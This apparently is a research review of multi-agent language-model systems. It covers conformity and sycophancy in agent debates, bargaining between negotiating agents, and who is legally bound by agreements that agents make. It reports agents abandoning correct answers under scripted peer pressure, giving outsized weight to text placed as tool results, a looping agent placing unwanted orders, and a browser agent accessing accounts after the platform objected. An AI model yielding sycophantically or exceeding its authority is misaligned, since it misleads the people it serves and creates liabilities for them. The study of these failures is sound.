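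On a set of hard arithmetic problems, Qwen teams were right 58.8 per cent of the time after debate, 61.0 per cent after reconsidering alone and 63.2 per cent after reading about unrelated problems. Mistral teams were right 20.7 per cent of the time after debate and 48.3 per cent after reconsidering alone. For Meta's Llama, the difference was too small to be conclusive. Debate did better than a single attempt in most cases, but the agents could have made the same gains by reconsidering alone.

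Much of the agreement also arose without any contact between agents. On hard questions from science, logic and accounting, 90 per cent of Qwen agents gave their team's most common answer after debate, but 82 per cent did so when they reconsidered alone. Copies of one model tend to agree anyway, so conformity does not explain the whole 90 per cent.

The Mistral result shows that peers can lead agents away from correct answers without making them conform. On the arithmetic problems, agents that held a correct answer abandoned it 70 per cent of the time after reading their peers' solutions. Yet the agents ended up agreeing with one another less than agents that had worked alone (42 per cent against 55 per cent). Reading nine other solutions seems to have confused them.

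Peers do still have a genuine effect, which Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) isolated in *Who Convinced Whom?* using three-agent teams. They interrupted agents that were about to change their answers and made them answer before writing any reasoning. Among Qwen agents that had just read their peers' messages, 65 per cent already gave the new answer, compared with 22 per cent of those reconsidering alone. Inserting neutral filler before the forced answer made little difference, so the gap does not depend on how much text comes in between. Many of these agents had apparently settled on an answer as soon as they read their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning. An agent's written explanation of why its colleague is right is therefore poor evidence that the explanation changed its answer.

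Debate made Batra and colleagues' teams about one percentage point more accurate than a simple vote on the agents' first answers, and for Llama even this small gain was uncertain. It also produced more unanimous wrong answers than reconsidering alone, by 3.1 to 7.4 points depending on the model. To express the loss of independence, the researchers calculated how many independent voters a team is worth:

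n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between agents' successes and failures on the same question. If the agents err independently, ρ is 0 and the team is worth three voters. If they always succeed and fail together, ρ is 1 and it is worth one. After twelve rounds of debate on questions that had first divided them, three agents were worth between 1.02 and 1.07 voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 if they had reconsidered alone.

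### Does post-training cause it?

If agents give way because post-training rewarded agreement, a model without post-training should resist its peers better. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) tested this in *Not Just RLHF* with small models from four families. Each model was given a multiple-choice question and prewritten messages in which three other models argued for the same wrong answer. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly on its own with a probability above 80 per cent.

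The untuned models gave way at least as often as their post-trained versions in 10 of 12 comparisons. Post-training sometimes made a model give way much less often. When the wrong answers appeared as a Qwen model's own earlier messages, the untuned version gave way 92 per cent of the time and the post-trained version 38 per cent.

No rater has scored an untuned model's answers, so the reward-based account cannot explain why it gives way. It more likely gives way because it is continuing a document, and in human writing, three arguments for answer A are usually followed by agreement with A.

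The reward-based explanation could still be partly right. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared models before and after the whole of post-training, so one stage may increase yielding while another reduces it by more. Shapira and colleagues' theory also fits a tendency that exists before post-training, since they propose that rewards amplify agreement the original model already shows. The results do rule out, at least for these small models, that post-training creates the tendency from nothing.

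Kumarappan and Mujoo also looked for where the peers' messages take effect inside a Llama model, which processes text in 32 successive layers. They ran the model with and without the messages, then copied its internal state from the run without them into the run with them, one layer at a time. Copying the state at layer 12 or earlier changed nothing, while copying it at layer 18 or later restored about 97 per cent of the lost probability of a correct answer. The damage therefore happens between those layers. It consisted mainly of weaker activity in features that normally respond to the subject matter. Undoing the increases in other features, including some that respond to consensus, made almost no difference. This is evidence, though from only one model, against the idea that social pressure switches on a separate mechanism for agreeing.

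Groups of agents can also become repetitive in ways that have little to do with sycophancy. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let groups of three agents talk with no set topic for up to 1,000 rounds. The agents kept introducing new words, but the conversations stayed close in meaning to how they began, and separate conversations resembled one another. Shifting a Llama model's internal activity away from a direction associated with sycophancy reduced a measure of compliance by 58 per cent, but the conversations narrowed as before. A single model talking to itself showed a similar pattern, so the narrowing may come from models taking their own output as input. Because these conversations had no right answers, they offer little evidence about why an agent abandons a correct answer.

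### Evidence, approval or repetition

Several findings fit informational influence. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) cites earlier Asch-style experiments in which models gave way more often when they were uncertain. But uncertainty cannot be the whole cause. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's standard test, the Llama model could answer every question confidently alone, yet it gave way on 76 per cent of them. Asch's students also gave way on questions they could easily answer.

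Agents also respond to a source's reliability. Batra and colleagues told them that a message came from either a professor or a member of the public, with either a good or a poor record on similar questions. In all three models, the record mattered more than the status. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a source with no description at all. An agent seeking the approval of important colleagues should have given more weight to status, though a professorship is also some evidence of knowledge.

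Other results are hard to explain as a sensible use of evidence. Kumarappan and Mujoo found that three anonymous arguments for a wrong answer persuaded a Llama model 36 per cent of the time. When they added a closing line stating that all three perspectives agreed on the answer, the rate rose to 81 per cent. The line contained no new evidence, since the model could already see the three answers. But it put the wrong answer in a confident summary just before the model responded, which could greatly affect the output of a system that continues text.

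The position of a message in the prompt had an even larger effect. Chat models distinguish between text from the user, text from the model itself and text returned by a tool. Deliberately poor, almost nonsensical arguments persuaded the model 30 per cent of the time when they appeared as user text and almost always when they appeared as a tool result. A designer who passes one agent's opinion to another through a tool call may therefore give it far more weight than intended.

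Agents also follow a crowd when it cannot approve or disapprove of them. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose unfamiliar songs with or without seeing how often others had downloaded them. Agents built on 13 models chose four titles from a list of 48, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. Some saw how many recommendations each song had already received. The agents exchanged no messages and got no reward for agreeing.

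The researchers measured how far the crowd had pulled the recommendations away from independent judgment:

D = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where pᵢ is song i's share of recommendations among agents that could see the counts, and qᵢ is its share among agents that could not. D is zero if the counts make no difference. On average it was nine times as high for agents as for people when the songs appeared in random order, and four times as high when the most popular came first. More capable models followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure. In the original data, people's choices drifted back towards the songs that people preferred independently in 15 of 16 groups, whereas agents showed no consistent correction. People heard the songs and could choose how many to try, so the gap may partly reflect the different task.

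Some researchers report pluralistic ignorance, a failure that sounds more distinctly human. It occurs when people privately reject a view but go along with it because they wrongly believe everyone else accepts it. Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Consensus*, looked for it in nine models. Four agents each decided separately whether a case, such as a hiring decision, should go ahead, stop or be reviewed further. They then read comments that hinted at a wrong decision without stating anyone's vote, decided again and guessed what the others had privately thought.

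Accuracy fell in every model, from 77 to 29 per cent for a small Qwen model and from 79 to 66 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 3.5 Flash got 77 per cent of its guesses about the others' private decisions wrong. But the researchers had written the comments themselves and sent the same ones to every agent. An agent that read them as a sign of what its colleagues thought was making a reasonable inference from misleading evidence. In human pluralistic ignorance, by contrast, group members mislead one another by hiding what they think.

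The benchmark also uses "private" and "public" to describe what an agent reads before deciding, whereas in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment with booths the distinction was about who would see the decision. A test of normative influence would keep the peers' messages the same but tell some agents that their peers will see their answers and others that nobody will.

The results of all these experiments can be explained without normative influence. Agents give weight to other answers, and sometimes to the reliability of the source, which resembles informational influence. But they also respond strongly to summaries that add no information and to a message's position in the prompt, so informational influence explains only part of their behaviour.

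### Whether a yielding agent still disagrees

A person who gives in to normative pressure usually keeps her own opinion. If agents did the same, that would be some evidence for a similar mechanism. Ni and Zou looked for signs of this inside four models. They asked questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as which city is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. To answer "Madrid", a model would normally work out "Spain" on the way, although neither the question nor the answer contains the word.

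Scripted peers then all gave a wrong answer, such as Rome. As the agent repeated it, the researchers used a technique that translates a model's internal activity into the words it is likely to produce. They compared how often the original country and an unrelated country appeared among the top 100 words. The original country appeared more often by 85 percentage points in the smaller of two Qwen models, 22 in the larger, 24 in Google's Gemma and 3 in Llama.

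So in at least three of the models, agents that said "Rome" often still had something like "Spain" active inside them. Strengthening that activity sometimes brought back the original answer in the two Qwen models, but not in Gemma or Llama.

Ni and Zou caution that this does not show a hidden belief, because the model may simply be recomputing the country from the question while producing another answer. One of their controls makes the comparison with human compliance even less certain. When a coordinator ordered agents to give a particular answer whatever they believed, the original country almost disappeared from the internal activity of three models and became much weaker in the fourth. Following such an order is the clearest case of an agent giving an answer other than its own, so a strong internal trace can hardly be a reliable sign of insincere agreement.

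In the main test of the same experiment, agents could see their own earlier answer while reading their peers'. When the researchers hid it, the smaller Qwen model gave way on 89 per cent of questions, up from 8 per cent. The larger Qwen model and Gemma also gave way more often. This resembles Deutsch and Gerard's finding that people resist a group better after writing down their own answer. Llama did the opposite, giving way on 71 per cent of questions with its answer hidden and 90 per cent with it visible.

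### Dissenters, mixed teams and private first answers

A single ally helps agents at least as much as it helped Asch's students. When Kumarappan and Mujoo replaced one of three wrong peers with one that argued for the correct answer, the share of questions on which their Llama model gave way fell from 76 to 5 per cent. The rate also fell by more than 50 percentage points when the messages appeared as the model's own text or as a tool's result. An ally that stated the correct answer without arguing for it produced 80 to 90 per cent of the benefit. The allies always favoured the correct answer, so the experiment did not test whether an ally with a different wrong answer would help, as it did in Asch's study.

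Dissent also worked in more situations than a warning in the prompt. The best warning Kumarappan and Mujoo tried reduced yielding by 65 points when agents faced the messages it was written to counter, but by only 14 to 28 points when they faced other forms of pressure.

But a designer can't arrange for the dissenter to be right. Human groups usually substitute a devil's advocate, who argues against the favoured option whatever its merits. In experiments by David Schweiger and colleagues in the 1980s, groups that used one made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues later found that people thought more originally when a group member sincerely disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate.

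A devil's advocate's sincerity may matter less to an agent than to a person, because the agent sees only the text, provided that the harness doesn't label the objection as role-play. The advocate will sometimes attack a correct majority, but this may do little harm when the agents know the answer. With three peers right and one wrong, Kumarappan and Mujoo's model gave way on fewer than 13 per cent of questions. A persuasive advocate might do more harm on questions that the model could not answer alone.

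Yao and colleagues tried a milder form of dissent by instructing agents to play roles ranging from "peacemaker", which agrees at the expense of accuracy, to "troublemaker", which disagrees when accuracy requires it. They recommend mixing the two, but their results for this are modest. The accuracy of two Qwen agents on CommonsenseQA varied only from 82.0 per cent with the worst combination to 83.9 per cent with the best. When a Qwen agent debated a Llama agent, the best result came from two troublemakers rather than a mix. Picking the best of dozens of combinations also tends to exaggerate the benefit, because some will do well by chance.

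Mixing models is another way to get disagreement, since different models may make different mistakes. In Yao and colleagues' debates without a judge, replacing one of three Qwen agents with Llama raised accuracy on MMLU Pro from 72.1 to 73.0 per cent, but on 1,000 questions a gain this small could easily be due to chance. On CommonsenseQA, a mixed pair without a judge did worse than either matched pair. Kong and colleagues found that mixing model families did not reliably broaden agents' open-ended conversations either. A mixed team may still be worthwhile if its members are all competent and err on different questions, but using several companies' models does not guarantee this.

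Private first answers have better support. If every agent records an answer before it sees any messages, the system can count independent votes. In Batra and colleagues' tests, this was about one percentage point less accurate than debate, but it would avoid most of the text that debate generates. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that debate used two to three and a half times as much text as reconsidering alone, which itself uses more text than a single vote.

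If a discussion is necessary, the harness can keep the recorded answers and show them to everyone. Sheshanarayana and colleagues did this after their misleading comments had taken effect. Depending on the model, 62 to 100 per cent of the agents that had abandoned a correct decision returned to it. This works only if most of the private answers are right. Even then it may not help, since revealing the answers left Llama slightly less accurate overall than the misleading comments alone had.

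Making agents more stubborn has a cost, because their peers are often right. Let p be the share of agents that are right before they read one another's answers, V the rate at which right agents then become wrong, and R the rate at which wrong agents become right. The share that is right changes by

(1 − p)R − pV.

On the arithmetic problems, Bertalanič and Fortuna found that the Qwen agents abandoned 6.9 per cent of their correct answers (V) and corrected 18.8 per cent of their wrong ones (R). If half of the agents start out right, one round of reading their peers' answers raises accuracy by about 6 percentage points, and a rule that stopped agents from changing their answers would prevent that gain. For the Mistral agents, V was 70 per cent and R was 10.7 per cent, so the same round would lower accuracy by about 30 points unless the rule was in place. Some of these changes would have happened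 without any peers. Even so, a designer who measures only how often agents abandon correct answers will tend to make the Qwen agents change their answers too rarely.

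## Do findings about human negotiation hold between agents?

Agents in a debate share a goal, so one that gives way to a better answer helps the whole team. In a negotiation, the parties they represent want different things, and an agent that gives way too readily costs its side money. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use agents to handle supplier deals, according to *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), a press release from MIT's Sloan business school. These companies could draw on decades of research into human negotiation, if its findings hold when both sides are agents.

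### What research on people has found

In distributive bargaining, the parties divide a fixed amount. When a buyer and a seller haggle over a used chair, every dollar the buyer saves is a dollar the seller loses. In integrative bargaining, the parties negotiate several issues that they value differently. A job candidate who cares most about working from home and an employer who cares most about salary costs can both gain if each gives way on the issue that matters less to them. Negotiators can create value through such trades as well as claim a share of it.

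Psychologists describe a negotiator's manner along two dimensions, warmth and dominance. Warmth means friendliness, sympathy and attention to the other side's needs, and dominance means firmness in pursuing one's own interests. A negotiator can be both very warm and very dominant. The findings being tested are that warmth helps people reach deals and leaves the other side satisfied, while dominance helps them claim more value.

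*Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) points out that studies of people support these findings only in part. Kopelman, Rosette and Thompson (2006) found that displays of positive emotion made deals more likely and won concessions. Jeong and colleagues (2019) found that a warm style led to worse economic results in distributive bargaining. Barry and Friedman (1998) found that agreeable people were at a disadvantage in distributive but not integrative bargaining. Because the human results vary this much, an experiment on agents can easily match one study of people and contradict another.

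### The MIT negotiation competition

In February 2025 Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues at MIT held a competition in which 253 entrants wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, so they differed only in their prompts. In the final round, 197 agents each negotiated with every other agent in both roles. Walsh describes the three exercises in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*: a buyer and a seller bargained over a chair, a landlord and a tenant over a rental contract, and a recruiter and a candidate over terms of employment. The final round produced about 120,000 negotiations, and MIT Sloan puts the competition's total at more than 180,000.

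Another model, GPT-4.5, scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. As a check, one of the organisers scored a fifth of the prompts. Their scores agreed at 0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 would be perfect. An agent called "The Art of the Deal", which was instructed to use ruthless tactics, scored 0 for warmth and 100 for dominance. "Therapist 2.0", which was instructed to put rapport above everything else but also to extract all the value it could, scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance.

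Warmer agents reached more deals. The organisers used a regression, a statistical model, to estimate how results varied with agents' warmth and dominance scores. In negotiations over the chair, the estimated chance of a deal was about 55 per cent for an agent with a warmth score of 0 and about 73 per cent for one with a score of 100. Dominance made almost no difference to this chance.

When warm agents reached a deal, however, they earned less from it, at least in integrative bargaining. An agent with a warmth score of 100 earned about 61 fewer points per deal, out of roughly 1,800, than an agent with a score of 0. When failed negotiations are included, the warm agent earned about 259 more points on average.

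A warm agent can earn less per deal than a dominant one but more per negotiation, because it closes more deals. Suppose a warm agent closes 90 per cent of its negotiations and earns 48 points from each deal, while a dominant one closes 70 per cent and earns 55. If a failed negotiation is worth nothing, the warm agent averages 0.9 × 48 = 43.2 points per negotiation and the dominant agent averages 0.7 × 55 = 38.5.

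The ranking depends on what each principal can get elsewhere. If a failed negotiation leaves the principal with an alternative worth a points, the averages become

43.2 + 0.1a for the warm agent and 38.5 + 0.3a for the dominant one.

The dominant agent does better once *a* exceeds 23.5. A company with plenty of other suppliers may therefore prefer the dominant agent, which walks away more often. Warmth may also matter less when the other side's alternatives are so poor that it will keep negotiating however rudely it is treated, Curhan told Walsh.

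The evidence that dominance helps agents claim value is weaker than the evidence that warmth helps them close deals. In integrative bargaining, dominant agents earned slightly more per deal but created slightly less joint value. In deals over the chair, the estimated effects of warmth and dominance on price were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The warmth and dominance scores together explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in points between individual negotiations, so a designer could predict very little about an agent's next deal from the warmth of its prompt alone.

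Other advice for human negotiators also worked well. The overall winner had its agent prepare for each negotiation by working out its own priorities, the other side's likely priorities and the point at which to walk away. It reached a deal 81 per cent of the time and ranked near the top for both creating and claiming value. This advice plausibly transfers because it works through analysis and doesn't require either side to feel anything. Some entrants also gained from tactics that have no equivalent in human negotiation.

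### Why warm agents might reach more deals

Among people, the usual explanation is that warmth builds trust, so the other side shares more information and looks for a solution. Hostility causes resentment, and a resentful person may refuse a deal that would benefit her. MIT Sloan describes the agents in similar terms, reporting that they walked away from "The Art of the Deal" rather than tolerate its tactics.

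But the prompt for "The Art of the Deal" also told the agent to open with extreme demands and never settle. A courteous agent that followed those instructions might have lost just as many deals. Entrants chose their agents' manner and demands together, so we cannot separate the effect of a friendly tone from that of a reasonable offer. Some cold prompts were also bad in other ways. One prompt that scored zero for warmth asked for the worst negotiator possible.

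Warm agents may reach more deals because a prompt to be kind makes them concede more, which would also reduce their profit from each deal. This seems more likely than the alternative, that models which learned to accommodate users in post-training also accommodate a friendly counterpart. If warmth worked mainly by making the other side concede, warm agents should have won better terms, but in integrative bargaining they won slightly worse ones. The first explanation is still uncertain, because warm agents may have closed some difficult, unprofitable deals that cold agents never closed.

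Imitation could also produce the result. Training text includes negotiation manuals, which recommend building rapport, and stories in which insulted people storm out. GPT-4o-mini may continue a friendly exchange with an agreement because that is how such exchanges usually end in writing. The organisers began every prompt by telling the agent to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation. This made agents follow the entrants' instructions more closely, but it could not remove anything from the model's weights.

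The result may also reflect a trait of GPT-4o-mini. The competition compared 197 prompts for that one model, so it cannot show whether other models would respond to warmth in the same way. Even related models can behave very differently in economic tasks. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tested two of Meta's Llama models in auctions with secret bids. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so no bidder can gain by misstating what the item is worth to it. In 30 auctions, the winning Llama 4 Scout agent bid its exact value every time, while the winning Llama 3.1 agent did so once.

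### Whether the other side was satisfied

After each negotiation, the agents also rated how satisfied they were, using the kind of questions researchers ask people. The organisers compared agents' ratings of their counterparts with people's ratings and found a correlation of 0.54, which means that a linear relationship between the two accounts for about 29 per cent of the variation in either. The agents' ratings therefore reflect something that people notice too, which makes them useful for predicting how a person might judge the same behaviour. They don't show that an agent felt satisfied, since a model can recognise behaviour that would please a person without being pleased by it.

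Counterparts rated warm agents higher almost entirely because negotiations with them were more likely to end in a deal, which is another reason for caution. In the regressions covering all negotiations over the chair, counterparts rated an agent with a warmth score of 100 about half a point higher than one with a score of 0. In the regressions covering only negotiations that ended in a deal, where ratings averaged about 5.7, the difference was only 0.02.

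A friendly counterpart is supposed to leave people more satisfied with the same deal. The competition offers hardly any evidence that this holds for agents, but its ratings may be too insensitive to detect the effect, because GPT-4o-mini gave nearly the same score after every deal.

### Engineering an agent's personality

Vaccaro and Curhan propose a method called personality engineering that could resolve some of these doubts, though their article reports no new experiment. Researchers would set an agent's warmth and dominance at chosen levels, such as 50 out of 100 for each, check that its behaviour matches, and measure the results. They could then pair every combination of levels with every other, or have an agent begin warmly and turn firm at a fixed point.

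Assigning each agent a level of warmth would clearly improve on the competition, where people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better ones. But an agent told to be warmer may also lower its price, so to separate the effect of tone from that of the offers, the researchers would also have to fix the offers and vary only the words around them.

Vaccaro and Curhan value agents partly because they can stay in character against a hostile counterpart and carry nothing over from one negotiation to the next. This makes experiments easier to control, but experiments with agents that start afresh each time can show little about whether warmth in one negotiation builds a relationship that helps in later ones.

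Vaccaro and Curhan acknowledge that a warm manner in an agent may not reflect the stable disposition it would indicate in a person. They also note that raising warmth from 60 to 70 may not change behaviour as much as raising it from 70 to 80, and that different models may express the same setting differently. They therefore recommend combining large experiments on agents with smaller ones on people, and correcting for the differences between the two.

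### Agents and people in the same game

Comparing agents directly with people is a better way to learn whether findings about human negotiation hold between agents than running a tournament between agents. For *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) devised a new trading game that models were unlikely to have met in their training text. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. Green chips are worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value for each of the other colours, between 10 cents and a dollar. A player who values blue chips at 20 cents can profit by trading them for green chips with a player who values blue chips at 90 cents. The players take turns to propose trades, three times each, and the others accept or refuse.

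The researchers had 216 people play in groups of three and paid them their gains from one game as a bonus. They then gave the same starting positions to groups of agents built on GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, two models from 2024, and to groups of conventional programs. Each conventional program estimated how much the other players valued their chips and chose the offer with the best combination of profit and chance of acceptance.

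In the version with three colours, people achieved 59 per cent of the greatest possible joint gain and the language-model agents up to 62 per cent, but they bargained differently. GPT-4o agents made cautious proposals that left the other players a large share of the gain, and these were usually accepted. People asked for more, though within the bounds of what seemed fair, and were refused more often.

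The conventional programs made the greediest proposals and were often refused, yet they achieved 74 to 80 per cent of the possible gain across the versions of the game. A refusal in this game uses up only one turn, and the programs used each one to narrow down the other players' values. But in the MIT competition, a failure to agree ended the negotiation. Aggressive demands can therefore succeed in one setting and fail in another even when the players feel the same about them.

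Qian and colleagues did not put people and agents in the same group, so their results don't show how GPT-4o's generous proposals would fare against people, who might take advantage of them. Other research also finds that agents agree readily. Vaccaro and Curhan summarise a study by Kirshner and colleagues of supply-chain negotiations, in which agents behaved much as people do but reached deals more often.

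Agents are not always cautious, however. *LLM Rationalis?*, a 2025 comparison of people with four models, found that the models took positions at the extremes of the range in which a deal was possible and held to fixed points regardless of their bargaining strength, while people adapted to the situation and to their opponent. An agent that concedes too much in one task may be too rigid in another, and advice to "be firmer" would help only in the first.

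Agents also fail to use what they know about the other side. Negotiation courses teach people to find out what the other side values and use it to bargain for a better deal. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave agents information about their counterparts' preferences. The agents described these preferences accurately in their reasoning but did not reliably get better deals. They often offered something the other side wanted without asking for anything valuable in return, and the opening offers largely determined the final terms.

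First offers strongly influence agents, as they do people, but the usual remedy did not carry over as well. When Cosentino and colleagues required agents to state what they wanted in exchange for each concession, individual messages looked more strategic but the final agreements were no more efficient.

Researchers disagree about whether better models will solve these problems. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that more capable models obtained more of the possible gains in supply-chain bargaining and more reliably avoided contracts that were worse for them than no deal. *LLM Rationalis?* found no improvement with better models. In retail bargaining, Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents paid around 2 per cent more than when both sides had equally capable ones. *PieArena: Language Agents Negotiating Against Yale MBAs* reports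 that its agents outperform trained business students, but better results would not show that the agents bargain as people do.

### Is early concession a form of sycophancy?

An agent that makes generous offers and accepts most of what it receives resembles a model that agrees with its user too easily. Albayaydh and Zhao propose that post-training causes both behaviours because it inclines models to be agreeable, which makes them concede early or settle for whatever sounds fair. The way developers connect agents makes this plausible. In Albayaydh and Zhao's sample code, each agent receives its opponent's messages where a user's messages would normally appear.

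Their experiments don't test the idea, as they acknowledge. Pairs of agents divided 100 units each of two goods, A and B. In the basic version, the first agent valued A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the second valued them the other way round. If the first agent receives x units of A and y units of B, the joint value is

(2x + y) + (100 − x) + 2(100 − y) = 300 + x − y.

The best division gives the first agent all of A and none of B, for a joint value of 400. Splitting both goods equally gives 300, or 75 per cent of the best. When Albayaydh and Zhao let agents talk freely, deals reached 75 per cent of the best value for one Llama model and 76 per cent for the other. The values varied somewhat between trials, but the results suggest that the agents traded little of one good for the other.

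This measure does not show which agent conceded. If the first agent concedes and accepts only 30 units of each good, the joint value is still 300, the same as in an even split. The agents may have missed the better trade because they wanted to seem fair, because they were too agreeable to hold out for it, or because they reasoned badly. Requiring them to send offers in a fixed format raised the figure to about 83 per cent for Llama 4 Scout, but that result is consistent with all three explanations.

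The other studies do not test the link between post-training and concessions either. Qian and colleagues show that GPT-4o agents were cautious but do not establish why. The MIT competition used a single model, and the organisers did not vary its training. A direct test would compare a model's concessions before and after post-training, as Kumarappan and Mujoo did for conformity.

A simpler experiment could at least distinguish agreeableness from poor reasoning. A researcher could ask an agent privately which of two deals is better for its principal, then have a counterpart press for the worse one. If the agent answers correctly in private but still accepts the worse deal, poor reasoning doesn't explain its choice. The researcher could also vary how friendly the counterpart is, while keeping its offers the same, to test whether friendliness makes the agent give in sooner.

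## Who is legally bound when an agent makes an agreement?

When a buyer's agent and a seller's agent settle on a price for two companies, the companies have usually made a contract, and a company that fails to perform can face a claim for damages. The agents themselves owe nothing in law. Law is one form of binding, which means anything that leaves a party worse off if it breaks an agreement it made. In this case, the law does that to the company, not to the agent.

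### Why software cannot be a party

Legal personality is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. People have it, and so do companies, which can own property, sign contracts and pay damages. Software currently does not. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* notes that an agent "cannot be sued, jailed or struck off". Even if someone won a judgment against an agent, they would have nothing to collect, because the agent cannot own anything and any money it spends belongs to somebody else.

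Lawyers also use the word "agent" in a narrower sense. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), an influential summary of US law, agency arises when one person asks another to act on his behalf and under his control, and the other consents. A lawyer who negotiates for a client is one example. According to a textbook by Kleinberger (2011), a computer program cannot be an agent in this sense, even if it does the same work.

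A human agent who signs a contract without authority may have to compensate the other side, and her principal may escape the contract if he did nothing to suggest that she had authority. Her authority depends partly on what she reasonably believed he wanted. When the agent is software, there is no second person to pay, and it is unclear what would count as the software's reasonable belief. Lawmakers have mostly avoided the problem by treating the program as a tool and holding its user to the agreements it makes.

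### Contracts that no person has read

The main US rules come from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), which the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted for the states and nearly all of them have adopted. Under Section 14, the parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". A person can also form a contract by dealing with the other side's program.

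A contract normally requires the parties to intend an agreement. The Commissioners' official comment explains that when machines make the agreement, this intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". In one of their examples, a carmaker's computer orders parts under preset conditions and a supplier's computer confirms the order. No employee of either firm decided to make that purchase, but both firms meant their systems to trade on those conditions.

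This reasoning fits a language-model agent less well, because a manager who tells one to get a good price on parts has not set the conditions in the same way and may not foresee the terms it accepts. The Commissioners wrote that programs might one day learn from experience and change their own instructions, and that courts could then interpret "electronic agent" accordingly. They left most questions about mistakes to ordinary contract law. Their special rule on errors helps a person who makes a mistake when dealing with a program, but not a company whose own program makes one.

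UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, addressed unexpected behaviour more directly in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024. A model law has no force until a state enacts it. Article 5 prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because no human reviewed it. Under article 7, the parties can agree how to attribute the system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", even if the outcome was unexpected. The accompanying guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) suggests asking who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. It describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality".

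Even when an agent's action legally counts as a party's own, that party may not have to pay. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026), imagines a company that tells its agent to buy 10 chairs at $100 each. The agent gets stuck in a loop and buys one chair 1,000 times. Under article 7, these are the company's orders. But under article 8, which states may leave out, the seller cannot rely on the orders if the company could not reasonably have expected them and the seller knew or should have known that the company did not expect them.

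A thousand separate orders for one chair would probably alert the seller to a mistake, but an order for 12 chairs instead of 10 would not. The company may have more trouble with the other condition, that nobody could have expected the mistake, because this becomes harder to argue the more often agents get stuck in loops.

A company can also become bound after an agent makes an unauthorised deal. Under the doctrine of ratification, a principal who knowingly accepts the deal's benefits takes on its obligations too. On Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming*, guests Bridget McCormack and David Hoffman discuss how this doctrine could bind companies to contracts their agents negotiate.

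### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case about a company's responsibility for its AI involves a chatbot that answered a customer's question wrongly. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother's death when Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after the trip, and the airline refused to pay.

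In February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, ruled in Moffatt's favour. It ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026).

In the passage of *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* quoted by Low (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and did not explain why. The tribunal wrote that this "in effect" made the chatbot a separate entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". News reports often attribute the separate-entity description to the airline itself. The tribunal held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. The airline's argument would probably have failed even if a human employee had given the advice, because employers are generally liable for their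 employees' negligence at work.

The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, not a contract made by the chatbot. According to the law firm Lerners, this required Moffatt to show that the airline owed him a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that he relied on the statement and lost money as a result. PYMNTS therefore goes too far in concluding that companies are liable for whatever their AI systems state on their behalf, because a company that had taken reasonable care might have won. The ruling also comes from a low-level tribunal, and Hedley (2024) writes in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* that it analysed the problem "only rather superficially".

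### Cases and statutes since 2024

More recent disputes involve software that acts for its user, but the leading one is about access to a website, not a contract. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. In March 2026 a federal judge found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken computer-access laws by continuing to access accounts after Amazon told it to stop, even though customers had given permission. Her order was addressed to Perplexity, because a court cannot usefully give orders to a browser. The appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case, according to Mondaq's *Authorized By The User, Blocked By The Platform*.

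Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed laws that rule out legal personality for AI, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, an essay on such legislation. These laws mostly confirm the existing legal position. Tennessee's law, enacted in April 2026, excludes artificial intelligence, software and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's statutes, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy.

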